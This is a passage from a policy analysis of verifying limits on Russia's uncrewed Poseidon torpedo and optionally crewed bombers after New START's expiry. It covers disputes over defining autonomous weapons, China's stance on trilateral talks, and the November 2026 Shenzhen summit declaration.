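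The vehicle's sensors would be poor evidence too, since a sonar that keeps it from hitting the seabed might also help it find a ship.

Checking whether a crewed aircraft can fly without its crew raises the same difficulty. An inspector could confirm that a B-21's cockpit had seats and working controls, but the aircraft's design also allows uncrewed flight. The United States could promise never to fly nuclear missions that way, but Russia would have to trust that promise.

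The United States and Russia have already disagreed over a simpler conversion, which involved hardware that inspectors could look at. To meet New START's limits, the United States altered 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons and disabled 56 launch tubes on its missile submarines. Russia complained that it could not confirm the changes were permanent.

### Partial remedies and what they would reveal

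| Measure | What it could establish | What it would leave open | What an adversary would learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhibition of one vehicle | Size and outward features | Its software, and whether other vehicles match | Hull and propeller shape, which help in predicting noise |
| Tags and seals | Whether a vehicle is declared, or a tube has been opened | Vehicles at secret sites | How many vehicles there are, and the base's routine |
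| Test data | That a test took place and how long it lasted | Behaviour in conditions nobody tested | Speed, depth and noise, if the data include them |
| Digital fingerprint of the software | Whether the program has changed since the last check | What the program does | When the owner updates it |
| Rules on hardware | That a part is present or missing | Whether the owner changes it later | Where to attack or jam a safeguard |

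Exhibitions work well when the question is about size or type. In November 2019 Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors under New START, before the weapon entered service. Russia had achieved nothing that January when it displayed the container of its 9M729 cruise missile to foreign officers and journalists to show that the missile's range was below the 500 kilometres at which a 1987 treaty banned such missiles. The United States stayed away, arguing that a static display does not show how far a missile can fly. An exhibition of Poseidon could settle the dispute over its length, but it could not show how the vehicle picks a target.

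New START had the United States and Russia exchange recordings of test data from up to five missile flights a year. Equivalent data for Poseidon would be more sensitive, because a recording of its speed, depth and noise would give the United States much of what it would need to design a torpedo to sink it. It would be safer for Russia to share only how long the reactor ran.

A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could record it one year and compare it the next without seeing any code. But they would need to trust the device that calculated it, and a legitimate software fix would change the fingerprint just as a new targeting mode would.

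Rules on hardware look more promising for aircraft than for torpedoes. A treaty could require a mechanical switch in a bomber's cockpit that a person has to hold down to arm a nuclear weapon, with no electrical route around it. Bypassing the switch would take physical work on every aircraft rather than a software update, and inspectors might notice that work. An uncrewed torpedo has nobody on board to hold a switch, so the best hardware rule might be to require a radio receiver and an antenna for recall. Inspectors could confirm that the antenna was there, but not that the software would respond to a recall order.

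Governments have sometimes accepted limits without inspection. Alongside the 1991 START Treaty, Washington and Moscow each promised to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea and to declare their plans every year. The US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships, so neither side could check whether the other complied. An unverified promise is weak, but it would suit a weapon as marginal as Poseidon.

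### Disputed words and old accusations

Washington and Moscow have already argued over whether a drone is a missile. The 1987 treaty that eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift. Russia said that armed American drones such as the Reaper met this definition and were therefore illegal. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return to base and can fly again. The American reading better reflects what the negotiators intended, although Russia's fits the treaty's wording. The two governments never resolved the dispute.

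China's definition of autonomous weapons would exclude almost every existing weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on the subject, China listed five features of the systems it wanted to discuss: they are lethal, they need no human intervention at any stage, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn and expand their own abilities in ways people do not expect. Russia's Poseidon, if it has no recall link, might meet three of these, but people order its release and there is no sign that it learns. China could therefore support a ban on weapons with all five features without affecting Poseidon.

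These disputes matter less for a treaty that counts launch tubes or bans nuclear-powered delivery vehicles, because neither has to define autonomy.

An American accusation that Russia violated the 1987 treaty also makes any hidden capability harder to negotiate about. The United States first made the accusation in 2014 and later identified the missile involved as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of several violations, including the drones. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

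American senators would be unlikely to accept a Russian promise about software that nobody could inspect. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and New START got only 71 in 2010, when relations with Russia were much better.

### Why Washington wants China included, and why China refuses

The American case for including China is that the United States now has to deter two large nuclear powers at once. A treaty that limits American forces to the level of Russia's would not stop China from building up to that level too.

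China answers that its arsenal is far smaller. It has about 600 warheads, while the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia more than 4,000. An equal ceiling for all three would either allow China a large build-up or force the other two to scrap most of their weapons. A freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent. China also relies partly on secrecy to protect its weapons from a first strike, so inspections would be riskier for it than for the larger powers.

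Russia has responded to the American demand by asking that Britain and France join as well, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Together, Britain and France have roughly 515 warheads, slightly fewer than China, and they refuse to join for much the same reason China does. If the United States accepts their argument, it is hard to see why China should abandon its own.

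None of this needs to delay a rule on Poseidon. China is not known to have such a weapon, and a US-Russian limit on Poseidon would not weaken the United States against China. The demand for Chinese participation becomes an obstacle only if the United States refuses to make any separate agreement with Russia.

China's refusal may be negotiable. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that before the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump told Fox News the Chinese had offered to stop their build-up if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. He called this "a hard thing", though he also said a country needs only about ten weapons. The cut would leave the United States with a stockpile of about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's total. Trump may have been describing a casual remark, but a specific number is easier to negotiate over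 than China's usual demand for deep cuts before any talks.

The Arms Control Association also notes that Xi did not repeat that demand in his published statement at the summit. This is weaker evidence, because Xi was hosting two presidents in front of cameras and had reason to leave out a complaint about their arsenals.

### The war in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States broke off the strategic stability dialogue, in which the two governments had met three times under Biden. The war also gave Russia its reason for keeping inspectors out. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd that Americans now wanted to inspect them. The fear that an inspector's report could help an attacker target the site with drones is a real obstacle, even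 if Putin was also looking for an excuse. That fear would apply just as strongly to a Poseidon storage site.

But the war has not stopped every exchange. Russia still notified Washington before the Burevestnik flight in October 2025. Giving notice of a test does Russia little harm and protects it from a dangerous misunderstanding, while letting inspectors into a base during a war may help its enemy.

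### From New START's expiry to the summit

Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to keep its limits for another year while the two countries negotiated a replacement, though this would not have restrained Poseidon. Trump told reporters in October 2025 that the offer sounded like a good idea, but Moscow says it never received a formal answer. When the treaty ended, Trump called for a new and improved one instead.

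In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant described Washington as wanting a "better" agreement that included China. A source told the paper that Moscow and Washington were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", because they would need long and detailed work by experts. American officials had denied reports of an informal deal to keep observing the old limits. Even so, DeCamp found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Each may have held back to avoid provoking the other, or because adding warheads takes time and money.

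Three weeks after Peskov's complaint, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said there was no basis for resuming talks. The two statements seem inconsistent. Moscow may want negotiations in principle, but only after the United States has improved relations, as Ryabkov had said in September. Or Peskov may mainly have wanted Washington to take the blame. Either way, neither government had offered the other terms for starting talks.

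### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and Xi met for 90 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way talks between leaders of their countries. Trump and Putin also met separately, and the Kremlin said Ukraine was the main subject (DeCamp, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*, 2026).

The Chinese government's website carries the full text of the joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The White House titled its version *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of the declaration's four numbered points deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth has two sentences, 36 words in all. In one, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev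 adopted in 1985. In the other, the three countries promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The text does not mention AI, unmanned weapons or human control. It includes no promise to negotiate limits and no date for the dialogue. It says the leaders are committed to "strategic stability", but they mean different things by the phrase. In a May 2025 joint statement on strategic stability, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and Russia condemned the American plan for a missile shield as destabilising. Trump can endorse the same phrase without agreeing to stop building the shield.

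Putin said afterwards that the three leaders had discussed the "different threats" AI creates, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), reports that Putin offered to work with the other two on AI governance. Neither report connects AI with nuclear weapons. When a journalist asked Putin what the leaders had discussed, he listed UN reform, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, shipping and the criminal court, but did not mention AI, according to the transcript in the Russian newspaper Zavtra. When asked what would come next, he made no prediction.

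The idea most relevant to unmanned weapons came from Xi, who, according to Xinhua, called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" among the three countries to reduce misjudgments. Such mechanisms could include a procedure for reporting a lost Poseidon, though Xi did not suggest one.

Russian officials lowered expectations quickly. On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to talk about starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States or among the three, although the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. He added that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing, Kommersant reported. Five days later, according to the news site Life.ru, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the foreign ministries would continue the leaders' work and might return to nuclear risks, although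 the presidents had just promised to do so.

*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) quotes Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, who welcomed the reaffirmation but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". His impatience is reasonable, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held similar discussions since 2009, and one of their few finished products was a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015 under China's leadership. The Shenzhen dialogue could at least add an entry for "human control" to that glossary.

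### Which obstacles block which agreements

| Obstacle | What it blocks | What could still go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can verify the software | A binding rule on target choice that depends on inspection | Limits on tubes and vehicles, or a ban on nuclear-powered delivery vehicles |
| Governments define autonomy differently | A ban on "autonomous" nuclear weapons | Rules based on a reactor, endurance or launch tubes |
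| Russia will not admit inspectors during the war | Limits on stored vehicles and warheads | A cap on carrier submarines, checked by satellite |
| Washington wants China in a new treaty | Overall limits on US and Russian forces | A separate US-Russian rule on Poseidon, if Washington allows one |
| Russia wants limits on missile defence | Most limits that Russia would find costly | Notice of tests and a procedure for lost vehicles |
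| Formal talks have not begun | Any new negotiated agreement | Existing agreements, and promises each country makes alone |

The absence of talks is the only obstacle that blocks every new agreement, and the governments could start talks whenever they chose. The demand for limits on missile defence is the hardest of the other obstacles, because it reflects a conflict over what each country wants to build, which better inspection methods would not resolve.

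The software problem is in practice permanent, but negotiators can sometimes avoid it by limiting hardware instead. A cap of two carrier submarines would restrict Poseidon whether or not its software could choose a target, but it would not cover a crewed bomber that could one day fly a nuclear mission without its crew. For the bomber, a public promise backed by national law may be the most that other countries can get.

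China's refusal and the dispute over Britain and France concern the negotiation over total warhead numbers. Tying Poseidon to that negotiation would give Russia more to bargain with, but it would also delay any action on a dozen weapons until three or five governments had agreed about thousands.

Giving notice of Poseidon tests is the option that faces the fewest obstacles, because the United States and Russia could agree to it without inspectors, a definition of autonomy, China's signature or an end to the war.
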